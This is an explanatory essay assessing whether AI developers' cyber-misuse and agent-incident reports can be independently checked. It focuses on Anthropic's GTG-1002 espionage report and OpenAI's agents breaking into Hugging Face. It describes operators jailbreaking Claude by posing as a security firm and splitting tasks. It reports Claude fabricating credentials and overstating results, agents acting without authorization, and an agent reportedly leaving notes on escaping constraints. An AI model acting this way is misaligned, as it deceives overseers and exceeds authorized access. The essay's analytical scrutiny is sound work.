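# Can AI developers' reports of cyber operations carried out with their models be verified?

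## What do AI developers report about cyber operations, and what would it mean to verify a report?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports on cyber operations (break-ins, attempted break-ins and preparation for them) that involved their models. Researchers and policymakers rely heavily on these reports because usually only the developer has a record of what people typed into the model and how it responded. Verifying a report means corroborating it with evidence that the developer does not control. The amount of such evidence varies from one statement in a report to another, so much of the work is separating reports into individual statements that can be checked.

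### Two kinds of report

A misuse report is a developer's account of outsiders using its model for harmful operations. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that the operators of an espionage campaign, which it labelled GTG-1002, had used its model Claude. An agent incident report is a developer's account of its own AI agents (programs in which a model takes a series of actions by itself) acting against real systems without authorization. OpenAI published one in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July.

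Misuse reports have the longer history, going back at least to 14 February 2024, when OpenAI and Microsoft each published a report on the same five groups with ties to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) announced that the company had closed accounts belonging to them, and Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) gave the technical detail. In January 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, published an analysis of state-backed groups using Google's assistant Gemini. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google report finds state-based hackers are using AI for research* (2025), those groups mostly used it for common tasks such as reconnaissance and vulnerability research. Google has since made its analysis a series.

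Anthropic's series of reports began with *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), which is dated March 2025 but came out on 23 April. More reports followed in August and November of that year. The September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including cyber operations.

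### Some security vocabulary

Both kinds of report borrow their terms from cyber threat intelligence. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) defines this as collecting, analysing and sharing information about threats so that organisations can anticipate, detect and respond to attacks.

Indicators of compromise are the most concrete information analysts share. They are technical traces, such as a domain, a network address or a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents), that let others find the same intrusion in their own records. Tactics, techniques and procedures describe more generally how an attacker works. For example, the address of a server that sent fraudulent emails is an indicator, while the habit of posing as a development agency in such emails is a technique. Analysts file techniques in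 shared catalogues, the best known of which is MITRE ATT&CK. In 2024, Microsoft proposed nine additions for attackers who use language models, including "LLM-informed reconnaissance". Indicators are far more useful for checking a report, because a matching server address links two observations, whereas many unrelated groups use the same techniques.

AI adds two kinds of record that older intrusions did not leave: the transcript and the chain of thought. A transcript records the prompts, outputs and tool calls (commands the model issues to other software) from one model run. It sometimes includes the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts.

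Attribution is the judgement of who carried out or sponsored an operation. Analysts seldom have proof, so they often attach a confidence level, usually low, moderate or high. The level rates how good the evidence is and how well its parts agree, not how probable the conclusion is. Microsoft gave no confidence level when it described one of the five groups it reported on as "linked to" a unit of Russian military intelligence and another as "assessed to be connected to" Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps, so readers can only guess whether the difference in wording was deliberate.

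### Six claims in one report

A developer can make up to six separate claims in a report, and the evidence for each sits in a different place.

| Component claim | Evidence that would settle it | Who holds that evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The event happened | Traces on the target's systems, or on servers the attacker rented | Victim; hosting provider |
| The model was involved | Transcripts whose commands and times match those traces | Developer (transcripts); victim (traces) |
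| How autonomous the model was | Complete transcripts with every human message, plus a record of what the operators did elsewhere | Developer (transcripts); often only the attackers (the rest) |
| Who was behind it | Reused servers and malware, account and payment details, secret intelligence | Hosting providers, security companies, governments; developer (account details) |
| What damage it did | Records of which data left the network and which systems changed | Victim and the investigators it hires; sometimes a regulator |
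| How new it is | A description detailed enough for others to compare with earlier operations | Developer (description); other security researchers (comparison) |

In an ordinary misuse case, the developer sees the prompts, the answers and the account. It often does not see the network under attack, because the operator can copy a script out of the chat window and run it somewhere else. This is presumably why OpenAI wrote that Charcoal Typhoon, one of the two groups with ties to China, had created content "likely for use in phishing campaigns". OpenAI could read the drafts but could not tell from its own logs whether anyone sent them. Microsoft likewise described a North Korean group, Emerald Sleet, asking a model about a publicly known flaw in a Windows support tool. Many defenders ask about the same flaw, and the question doesn't show that the group later used it in an attack. The developer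 sees more when the model itself runs the commands, because the results pass back through the developer's systems, but it still sees the victim only from the attacker's side.

A developer's logs may also cover only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes actors, apparently from China, who seemed to have used or tried to use models from both OpenAI and another American lab. Some operations leave no developer logs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review with more than 100 expert contributors, points out that attackers can run capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, offline and without oversight.

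The victim, by contrast, can recover the logins, commands and malicious files, but a script works the same way whoever wrote it, so model involvement has to be inferred from style and circumstance. Austin Larsen, an analyst in Google's threat team, reported a criminal group using an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw for which no fix yet exists, and wrote that the team "believe" the attackers developed it with the help of AI (Larsen, 2026, *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*). One exception is that some malware contacts an AI service while it runs, and anyone with a copy of the file can in principle find that call in the code.

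The February 2024 reports are a decent example of combining the two views. Microsoft started from servers and other infrastructure it already associated with known groups and passed what it saw to OpenAI, which could then look for misuse on its own platform. Microsoft was tracking more than 300 threat actors at the time, including 160 nation-state groups, and an AI lab with only chat logs would have struggled to identify who was behind the accounts. Together, the two companies produced better evidence than either could have alone. However, they were business partners, and neither published the prompts, account identifiers or network addresses that a third party would need to repeat the match.

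Claims about autonomy are harder to verify because the answer depends on what is counted. Suppose an operator chooses every target and types ten instructions, and the model then runs 990 commands. The model did 99% of the work if we count actions, but none of it if we count choices of target. If a developer publishes an autonomy share (the fraction of an operation that it credits to the model) without naming the unit, nobody can check the number, even with every transcript.

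Novelty is in some ways the easiest claim to assess from outside, but people who read the same evidence can describe it differently. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) announced in November 2025 that attackers were deploying novel AI-enabled malware "in active operations", and called this a new phase of abuse. Bengio and colleagues drew on Google's findings but described this type of malware as experimental, with significant practical constraints, because it depends on an outside AI service and the provider can cut it off by suspending the account. They also concluded that AI had so far mostly sped up or scaled existing methods. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) summarized the last quarter of 2025 in terms of productivity gains in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. None of these statements is false on its face,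 but a reader who wants to know how new the malware is will learn more from the description of it than from adjectives such as "novel" or "experimental".

In agent incidents, by contrast, the developer ran the agents, so it knows which model acted and should hold the instructions, the transcripts and the test configuration. Once the developer has come forward, attribution in the usual sense is mostly unnecessary, and the open question is whether any person told the agents to attack. The victim begins with an intrusion by an unknown party and may need the developer to identify that party. In both kinds of report, establishing the damage still falls mainly to the victim.

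### Three grades of checking

Any reader can check some claims, only an outsider with confidential access can check others, and nobody outside the developer can check the rest. A report usually contains a mixture, so these grades apply to individual claims rather than to whole reports.

Readers can check a claim only if the developer publishes something they can use, such as a file hash to look up in a malware collection, a domain with a public registration record, or a server address to search for in their own logs. Developers often publish nothing of this kind. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Thwarts Hacker Attempts to Misuse Claude AI for Cybercrime* (2025) noted that Anthropic gave no technical indicators, such as IP addresses or prompts, in the misuse report it published in August 2025. Someone with only the published text could judge little more than whether the cases were plausible.

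Outsiders with confidential access can check more. Anthropic (2025) wrote that it had shared its findings on those same August cases, including indicators of misuse, with third-party safety teams, and its September 2026 report mentions sharing intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Microsoft made a firmer promise in 2024 that if it catches an attacker using another company's AI service, it will notify that company and hand over relevant data so that the company can verify the finding independently. Such sharing is useful to defenders, but it counts as verification for the public only if the outsider then reports what it found, including anything that didn't match the developer's account. Until then, readers are still taking the developer's word, though perhaps with slightly more reason to, since a false claim would be easier to expose.

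Other claims can be checked only with the company's internal records. Microsoft wrote in 2024 that its research with OpenAI had "not identified significant attacks" using the models they monitored closely. To test that, an outsider would need every user's logs and the companies' methods for searching them. Microsoft also called its five profiles a sample of the activity it had observed, and only the two companies know what the sample omits. Claims like these are inherently hard to check, unlike claims that remain unchecked because the developer has not given outsiders access. An auditor with transcripts could recompute the share of the work a model did autonomously, provided the unit of work was well defined. The same auditor could do little to check Microsoft's statement about significant attacks without redoing the whole search.

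Confirming one claim in a report does not confirm the others. A company that finds a published server address in its firewall records has good evidence that the attacker contacted it. But it can't tell from those records whether a model wrote the commands or how much of the operation the model ran.

### From single reports to trends

Even if every published report were accurate, it would be hard to tell from them how far AI has changed cyberattacks overall. Bengio and colleagues see strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers actively use AI, but they consider it uncertain whether this has increased the overall scale or severity of attacks. Evidence of adoption comes mainly from incident reports and threat intelligence, which they write "rarely allow for confident attribution". Attribution here means linking a trend to AI, rather than identifying an attacker. A rise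 in attacks may come from AI, from something unrelated, or from defenders detecting more.

Bengio and colleagues' comparison of threat types suggests that the connection is loose. They quote a security company's figure that the volume of data stolen by ten major ransomware families rose by 92.7%, but they judge AI's contribution to data and credential theft to be limited and probably secondary. They think AI very likely did contribute to phishing and deepfakes, because the task is clearly within its abilities and several sources describe multiple actors using it. That inference is reasonable, but they did not measure AI's contribution. They also wrote that no one had reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish. They published in February 2026, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so that statement should not be read as current.

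*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how widely people use AI and how much harm each use does. (A longer list of cases from a developer could therefore reflect better detection, more customers or more dangerous attackers.) The paper tries to estimate harm and exposure (the number of opportunities for harm) separately, and then to compare two periods.

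One of Mengesha and colleagues' test questions was how many financial firms with at least 1,000 employees suffer a data breach each year as a result of AI-enabled attacks. They found no public source with complete data. The AI Incident Database, which collects news reports, had one matching case for the year to October 2024 and two for the year after. In Verizon's annual survey of data breaches, confirmed breaches across finance and insurance rose from 927 to 1,300, while those at large organisations in the sector fell from 117 to 50. The researchers attributed the drop to noise and to changes in who supplies Verizon with data. No source sorted the breaches by AI involvement, so they assumed that AI now plays some part in practically every sophisticated attack on the sector. That assumption makes a count of AI-enabled attacks hard to distinguish from a count of all attacks. They judged the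 trend unclassifiable.

Strictly, the result is about large financial firms, but the reasons behind it are more general: attackers disclose nothing, and failed attacks go unreported. The independent sources are also not wholly independent of AI developers. Verizon's 2026 edition reported that the median actor sought AI help with about 15 distinct techniques, but that figure rests on 793 cases supplied by Anthropic's Safeguards Team. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that government authorities, to whom financial firms disclose breaches directly, may already hold enough data to answer the question.

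## How much of Anthropic's 2025 espionage report could outsiders check?

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic published a 13-page report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, and a shorter summary under the same title on its news page. Neither names a victim or includes any indicators of compromise. Outsiders could therefore do little more than compare Anthropic's statements with each other and with what the company later told reporters and Congress. That comparison is still informative, especially about the claim that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work.

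### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic wrote that it detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days investigating, banning accounts as it found them. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. The group went after roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, and broke into "a handful" of them.

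In Anthropic's account, the operators built software that split an attack into small jobs and handed them to copies of Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs. After a person entered a target, Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, tried to exploit them, collected credentials and sorted the stolen data, using standard security tools along the way. People approved the move from mapping to attacking, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of what to take. To get past Claude's training against harmful behaviour, the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and kept each job small enough to look innocent.

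Two Anthropic employees later gave more details. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, gave an interview for CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Logan Graham, who heads the team that studies how people could misuse Claude, testified under oath on 17 December 2025. The hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), includes his testimony.

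### Did it happen, and did it involve Claude?

Readers must take Anthropic's word that its investigation "validated" the successful intrusions, because the company did not explain how. The method matters because Anthropic also wrote that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data, for instance by claiming to have credentials that didn't work. An investigator who relied on Claude's own progress reports would have counted some break-ins that never occurred. Anthropic could have avoided this by reading the raw output of the tools, which Claude did not write, or by asking the victims. Either would be reasonable, but readers can't tell which it did.

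Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained on LinkedIn that the report had no indicators of compromise and nothing defenders could act on. In comments that The Stack reported, an offensive security specialist who writes as djnn listed what a threat report normally contains, such as domains, file hashes, the attackers' tools and the dates of phishing emails, and pointed out that Anthropic had supplied none of it. Both were right about what was missing. Without indicators, a company worried about being one of the 30 targets had nothing to search for in its logs. However, their absence is not evidence that Anthropic invented the campaign.

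Anthropic is in a much better position to know whether Claude was involved, because it holds the transcripts, but it published none of them.

Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted the story on other grounds. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), he asked why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when everyone else gets flattery, refusals and nonsense. His description fits many people's experience in 2025, but he treats the 90% as a success rate, whereas Anthropic meant it as the share of the work Claude did. Anthropic also reported that most targets kept the attackers out and that Claude often gave its operators false results, so their experience was closer to Tentler's than the 90% figure suggests. Knowing how often Claude refused or failed would settle his question. Anthropic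 could presumably count this from its logs, but it did not publish a figure.

The Stack compared Anthropic's report with an October 2025 report by the security company Volexity about a different group with suspected links to China. Volexity published indicators, so its readers could look for the intrusions. But it had no access to the attackers' chat logs, so it had to infer their use of language models from the pace and variety of their campaigns and from some nonsensical decisions. Anthropic had direct evidence of how its model was used, but its readers had no way to find the intrusions.

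### How much of the work did Claude do?

The 80 to 90% figure is the most quoted number in the report, and Anthropic has described what it measures in several ways. In the report, it is a share of "tactical operations" and of "all tactical work", with people contributing 10 to 20% of "total effort". On the news page, it is a share of the campaign. Graham told Congress that it was a share of the work that previously required humans, and in his written testimony he called it a share of the campaign's tasks. The last description is the most definite, but he did not define a task or say how many there were.

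Claude's share of the work depends heavily on the unit used to measure it, as two tables in Anthropic's report show. One covers finding and exploiting a weakness, and the other covers extracting a database. Both list what Claude and the human operator did and how long each took. Dividing Claude's part by the total gives the following shares.

| Example and unit | Claude | Humans | Claude's share |
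| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploiting a weakness, by time | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 86–99% |
| Extracting a database, by time | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 86–99% |
| Exploiting a weakness, by numbered task | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| Exploiting a weakness, by action within those tasks | 14 | 2 | 88% |
| Extracting a database, by numbered step | 9 | 2 | 82% |

The low end of the time range pairs Claude's shortest run with the longest human review (in the first example, Claude worked for 60 of the 70 minutes), and the high end pairs the longest run with the shortest review. Longer runs probably needed longer reviews, and pairing the figures that way gives 95 to 97%, which is above Anthropic's range. Counting numbered tasks in the first example gives 71%, which is below it. Anthropic offered the tables as examples, so they don't have to average out to the figure for the whole campaign. But the same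 table supports 71%, 88% or 99% depending on the unit, and nobody outside the company can tell which kind of count produced "80 to 90%".

Time is also an awkward measure because an hour of Claude's running time is not equivalent to an hour of a person's work. Klein and Graham both instead estimated that the operation would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. Graham called this a preliminary estimate and described the ten as managed by one human operator. If all eleven did equal amounts of work, the ten that Claude replaced would account for 91% of the labour. This measure is more meaningful than minutes, but it depends on a guess about how human hackers would have done the same job.

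All of these calculations leave out the work of building the framework, which Klein told CyberScoop was the hardest part and "human intensive". If building it took 200 hours, to pick an arbitrary number, and the attackers used it against 30 targets, that would add almost seven human hours per target. If each target went through both example sequences at their midpoint lengths, Claude's share of the time would fall from about 95% to about 48%. The real number of hours could be much lower or higher, and Anthropic probably can't supply it unless the attackers built the framework with Claude.

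The tables probably also understate the human share of the work during the attacks, though there is no way to say by how much. Anthropic wrote that Claude's fabrications required "careful validation of all claimed results", and Graham testified that operators had to spend more time on validation as a result. Two to ten minutes is not long to validate up to four hours of output. The operators could have done much of this checking outside Claude, where Anthropic would not see it. Klein also described a human review after Claude listed a target's systems and before it began testing them, but the table for that stage shows no human action until Claude has written and tested an exploit.

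Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but asked for more detail. She wrote that outsiders still did not know how often people had to intervene, where the model hallucinated, or which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools.

### Do the request rates prove autonomy?

Anthropic did not publish a count of human and AI actions to support its percentage. It relied on the operation's tempo, request volume and activity patterns, and wrote that the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". According to the report, Claude handled thousands of requests at the operation's peak, at a rate of several operations per second.

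That rate rules out a person typing each request, but it doesn't show that Claude was making the decisions, because ordinary scripts also run faster than people. Anthropic says the framework's "orchestration logic" kept track of the attack and managed the transitions between phases, so people had written some of the decision-making into the software beforehand. A request is also not the same as a decision, since a coding agent typically sends a new request every time a tool returns a result.

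The total request rate also reveals little about any single attack. If the framework worked on 30 targets at once and sent one request per target every ten seconds, it would reach three requests a second. Nor does a peak rate show what happened during the rest of the campaign. Two operations with the same peak could have very different amounts of human involvement, so a figure as specific as 80 to 90% can't have come from the request rate alone.

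Anthropic's second argument was that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out. The company took this to confirm that Claude was analysing stolen information "rather than generating explanatory content for human review". But the table on database extraction ends with Claude writing a summary report and a person reviewing its findings. One would also expect a large input and a short output if Claude were summarizing the data for a human reader.

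The speed claim also contained an error. Anthropic originally wrote on its news page that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second". On 14 November, the day after publication, it corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", and the notice is still at the foot of the page. The correction lowers the claimed rate by a factor of at least several hundred. At two requests a second, 2,000 requests take about 17 minutes, so the corrected wording could describe a fairly short burst. Anthropic did not explain in the notice how the mistake arose. The current copy of the full report has the lower rate and no correction notice.

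By then, the higher number had already spread. Mike Bell, founder of the security company Suzu Labs, repeated it in *Anthropic's AI disclosure*, a column he wrote for SC Media less than a day after the report came out. He asked how the attackers had paid for so many requests and escaped detection while making them. His questions were sensible, but the number behind them was wrong. Anthropic deserves some credit for correcting it quickly and visibly, but readers depended on the company to catch its own mistakes because only Anthropic had the logs.

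### Who was behind it?

The full report gives no evidence or confidence level for its statement that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. On its news page, Anthropic says it holds this view with "high confidence". "Kostas T", a security consultant quoted in The Stack, objected that defenders had received no indicators and no hint about the attribution.

Klein and Graham later gave some of the reasoning. Klein said that the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and that the targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want. He also said that the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday, but that he could not disclose everything. Graham cited technical evidence from the network the attackers used to disguise their traffic, the choice of targets, and the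 fact that the operators kept to Chinese working hours, including lunch breaks, and national holidays.

The infrastructure is the strongest item on this list and the one outsiders can't examine. Activity during office hours fits anyone who keeps a normal schedule in that time zone, and a careful attacker could imitate it.

The holiday is the only detail that readers can compare with public information. Graham testified that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity, so that activity began around the start of September at the earliest. Anthropic banned the accounts over the ten days after detection. Mainland China had no public holiday in September 2025, and the National Day break started on 1 October. This mismatch may have an innocent explanation. The operators may have used their accounts before the attacks began, or Klein may have meant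 a commemoration without a day off, such as the anniversary of Japan's surrender on 3 September. But neither he nor Graham named the holiday, so this evidence is weaker than it sounds.

Other critics found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model at all. The Grugq, a security researcher, asked why they needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a state-sponsored group could have built something in-house and avoided detection. She suggested that the hackers wanted Washington to notice, which presupposes that the attribution is correct. Graham's simpler explanation was that the attackers probably chose Claude for its coding and agentic abilities. That seems more likely than a deliberate signal, although there is no direct evidence for either. The use of an American model is only a weak reason to doubt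 the attribution.

Anthropic has since used softer language, calling the case a "suspected state-sponsored campaign" in its September 2026 report without explaining the change. This may just be house style, because the same report uses "suspected" for state-sponsored groups in general.

### What damage did it do?

Anthropic wrote that the attackers took credentials, system configurations and other sensitive data, and created hidden accounts to keep their access. It also wrote that "evidence suggests" they passed this access on to other teams, but did not describe the evidence. It gave no figure for the volume of data stolen or the number of people affected. The most precise count of victims comes from Klein, who said in a news article archived by the AI Incident Database that as many as four intrusions succeeded.

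Four successes against 30 targets is a rate of about 13%. Bell, whose only figure for the successes was "a handful", estimated 10 to 17% and noted that the rate could reflect either good defences or a weak method. Ars Technica asked whether the attackers would have done better with more people and less automation. Nobody can answer that without knowing how a human team would have done against the same 30 targets. A low success rate may be acceptable to an attacker who spends only a few minutes of human time on each attempt.

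Because Anthropic did not identify the targets, others have described them differently. CyberScoop's article opens by describing a claim that the group breached at least 30 organizations, but 30 was the number targeted. *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, by Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, refers to approximately 30 US targets in its summary of the December hearing. But Graham's written testimony for that hearing refers to foreign governments and global companies. Readers can correct both errors from Anthropic's statements, but they can't find out how many of the targets were American or whether any of the successful intrusions were in the United States.

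### How new was it?

Anthropic believes the campaign was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run mostly without human intervention. It said people had directed the operations much more closely in a case it reported earlier in 2025.

Beaumont told Ars Technica that the attackers weren't inventing anything new and that their techniques were off-the-shelf and already detectable. Anthropic agrees with much of this. It wrote that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools, and Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. The disagreement is over whether having a model coordinate familiar tools counts as a significant change. Ars Technica reported that many researchers compare AI to Metasploit, a decades-old hacking toolkit that, in their view, did not make attacks much more severe. Michael Coates, an investor and former corporate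 security chief who testified alongside Graham, thought the coordination was a meaningful shift even if the methods were old.

Coates has the better argument if Anthropic's description is accurate, because Metasploit does not read what it finds and decide what to try next. But that depends on how much Claude decided and how much the framework decided for it, which outsiders can't judge without the missing transcripts. The claim to be "first" is easier to assess. It covers only documented attacks, so an earlier published case would refute it. CyberScoop mentioned that New York University researchers had automated large parts of a ransomware attack with a similar framework earlier in 2025, but that was research, not a real operation.

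Daniel Card, another security professional, mocked the attention the report received, because most organisations still struggle with weak passwords and unpatched servers. He may well be right about priorities, but that is no reason to think the report is false.

Anthropic also made a broader claim with less support, that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models". It acknowledged in the same sentence that it can see only how people use Claude. Other developers would have to confirm the claim from their own logs.

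### Anthropic's replies and the search for corroboration

Some critics treated the report as marketing or lobbying. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. But Anthropic also admitted in the report that its model frequently exaggerated its results and made up credentials, and that attackers talked it into helping them. A pure advertisement is unlikely to have included these admissions, so they make it less likely that Anthropic invented the whole episode. They don't support the 80 to 90% figure, and if anything they count against it.

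Anthropic mainly answered the complaint about indicators by saying it had shared them privately. Klein told CyberScoop that technology firms, research labs and others with information-sharing agreements had received them, and that the company did not want to give them to the general public. Graham said the recipients included other frontier AI labs. Anthropic also notified authorities and, "where appropriate", the affected organisations. All of these parties could in principle confirm or dispute parts of the account.

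Congress took up the case quickly but relied mostly on Anthropic's account. On 26 November, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the campaign, citing the company's disclosures and public reporting. Its press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), called the operation "partially autonomous". At the hearing three weeks later, one of the two subcommittee chairmen described attacks with "little to no human interaction", a stronger claim than Anthropic's. Coates cited Anthropic's report as his source, and Royal Hansen of Google referred to the attack "described by Anthropic".

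Graham's testimony is a somewhat stronger commitment than a company report, because a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, but it is still Anthropic's account. One member asked what visibility the Department of Homeland Security and CISA have when attackers misuse AI tools, and Graham said he was not familiar with the specifics. When another asked which part of the department he should thank for working with Anthropic, Graham offered to follow up. No official who had seen the evidence testified at the hearing, though Graham's answers do not suggest that the agencies knew nothing.

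The day after the report came out, Bell listed five things that would strengthen it: indicators that independent researchers could analyse, statements from victims, government corroboration, validation by outside security researchers, and more detail on how Anthropic detected and responded to the campaign. Anthropic has since supplied some of that detail. Graham testified that automated systems, including classifiers for cyber misuse and pattern-matching rules, had triggered a human investigation. For the other four, a limited search up to December 2026 found no victim, government agency or security company that had publicly confirmed the campaign from its own evidence, and none that had contradicted Anthropic's account.

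Some later sources that appear to corroborate Anthropic's account only repeat it. The MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, for example, now has an entry for the campaign, which it attributes to a "likely China nexus" group. The entry lists more than 20 techniques, and all of them cite the same source, apparently Anthropic's report.

Anthropic's September 2026 report says that the method it described in November 2025 has spread to every class of attacker the company has investigated since. That is relevant to whether the first case was plausible, but it comes from the same company. Another case in the report is easier to check. Anthropic included indicators for a Russian espionage group it calls GTG-20006, noted that its attribution was consistent with public reporting on a known Russian group, and cited a July 2026 Microsoft report that described the same method of stealing data and delivering malware.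 Readers can compare the two companies' accounts of that method, which they have never been able to do for GTG-1002.

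## Do developers gain or lose by reporting attacks?

Readers who can't check a report often ask who benefits from it instead. A developer can gain by reporting an attack, because a model that can break into companies looks powerful, but the developer can also lose, because customers, courts or regulators may hold it responsible. Which effect is larger depends on the kind of report, and often on the individual claim. The developer's motives affect how much weight a claim deserves until someone corroborates it, though they never settle whether the claim is true.

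### Reasons to exaggerate

In The Guardian's *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, argued that OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face was marketing. He compared it with OpenAI's announcement on 14 February 2019 that its language model GPT-2 was too risky to release. That warning drew interest from far outside the research community, and in July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company. Thickstun wrote, "loudly proclaim how dangerous AI is, and investors will hear how powerful it is." In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, he added that OpenAI was explicitly warning of danger while implying that its technology deserved large investments and "privileged regulatory status".

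The motive is plausible for a company that keeps raising money. The GPT-2 story is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because an investment five months after a warning doesn't show that the warning caused it. The 2026 announcement was also easier to contradict than the 2019 one. In 2019, OpenAI predicted that other people might misuse a model they had not seen, whereas in 2026 it named its own models as the source of an intrusion that Hugging Face had made public five days earlier. Thickstun objects to how OpenAI presented the intrusion, but he does not deny that it happened and even calls it "remarkable evidence of cybersecurity expertise".

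Developers also sell to defenders. In its report on GTG-1002, Anthropic advised security teams to experiment with AI for tasks such as detecting threats, and argued that the abilities that help attackers also make Claude crucial for defence. A company that sells a remedy for a threat it describes has a reason to make the threat sound large, though the advice may well be good.

A third possible gain is favourable regulation. After Anthropic published the GTG-1002 report, the US senator Chris Murphy called for tougher rules on AI. Yann LeCun replied that Murphy was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Regulatory capture here means getting rules that suit the company and shut out its competitors, in this case the makers of open models. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack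 fears for regulatory capture* noted that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of much the same thing. LeCun also had a stake, as he worked for Meta at the time. He has since founded AMI Labs, an open-source AI company that raised €1 billion in a day, according to TechCentral.ie.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since denied part of the charge. In a letter that Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quoted in July 2026, he wrote that Anthropic was not advocating "for a ban on open-weights models as a category". The same article reported that the company had lobbied for restrictions on open models. Both can be true, because restrictions short of a ban could still hurt Anthropic's competitors. Critics argue that compliance costs only large labs can afford would be enough to do so, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals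 for regulating open AI models*. The law firm considers the case for restricting open models much stronger once models consistently beat human experts at offensive security. A report that a model hacked companies on its own is therefore evidence in that debate, whatever the developer's reasons for publishing it.

Developers sometimes extrapolate from an incident much further than the evidence supports. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei warned that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could, within 6 to 12 months, build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) capable of "taking over the entire internet". Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning". *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports his objection that Amodei had not explained how the break-ins would work, how the botnet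 would survive or how it would escape law enforcement. Martin's criticism is fair, but it applies to the forecast and not to the claim about the July attack on Hugging Face, which has separate evidence.

If OpenAI hoped the Hugging Face incident would turn policymakers against open models, the plan went badly. Hugging Face analysed the attack with an open Chinese model, GLM 5.2, because the safeguards on American frontier models blocked the work. Nvidia soon launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open security tools. Platformer regarded the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort. OpenAI itself signed an Nvidia-led letter defending open models, although it had reportedly lobbied for restrictions on Chinese ones. The outcome doesn't prove that OpenAI had no such plan, but it shows how hard it is to infer a company's motive from what happened afterwards.

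### Reasons to stay quiet

Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, called the idea of a marketing stunt "ridiculous". OpenAI had lost control of its models, which had hacked one of its partners, and the company had not noticed for several days. Law enforcement was also involved. Newton gave more weight to the idea that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of capability, but he doubted that any benefit would outweigh the harm of admitting to a model it couldn't control. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

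Newton also quoted a reader who dismissed a leak as part of the same sales pitch. The leak, which Reuters reported citing unnamed people, was that an OpenAI agent had left notes on how to escape the company's internal constraints. If embarrassing leaks also count as marketing, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the marketing theory.

Reporting an agent incident most obviously exposes the developer to legal risk. Breaking into someone else's computers is a crime in most countries, and a public account of the break-in is useful to prosecutors and to anyone who wants to sue. Regulators may also take an interest, and by September 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Business customers may hesitate to give agents access to their systems if the developer couldn't contain the same agents in a test. These harms are hard to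 quantify, just as Thickstun could not say how much of Microsoft's $1 billion was due to a press release.

A company that plans to sell shares to the public faces both pressures. It wants investors to see a powerful product. But companies registered with the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), must disclose their material risks and may be liable for misstatements and misleading half-truths, as Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) explain in *Whose Risks Count?*. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Telling an impressive story about an escaped model is therefore riskier in a share prospectus than in a blog post.

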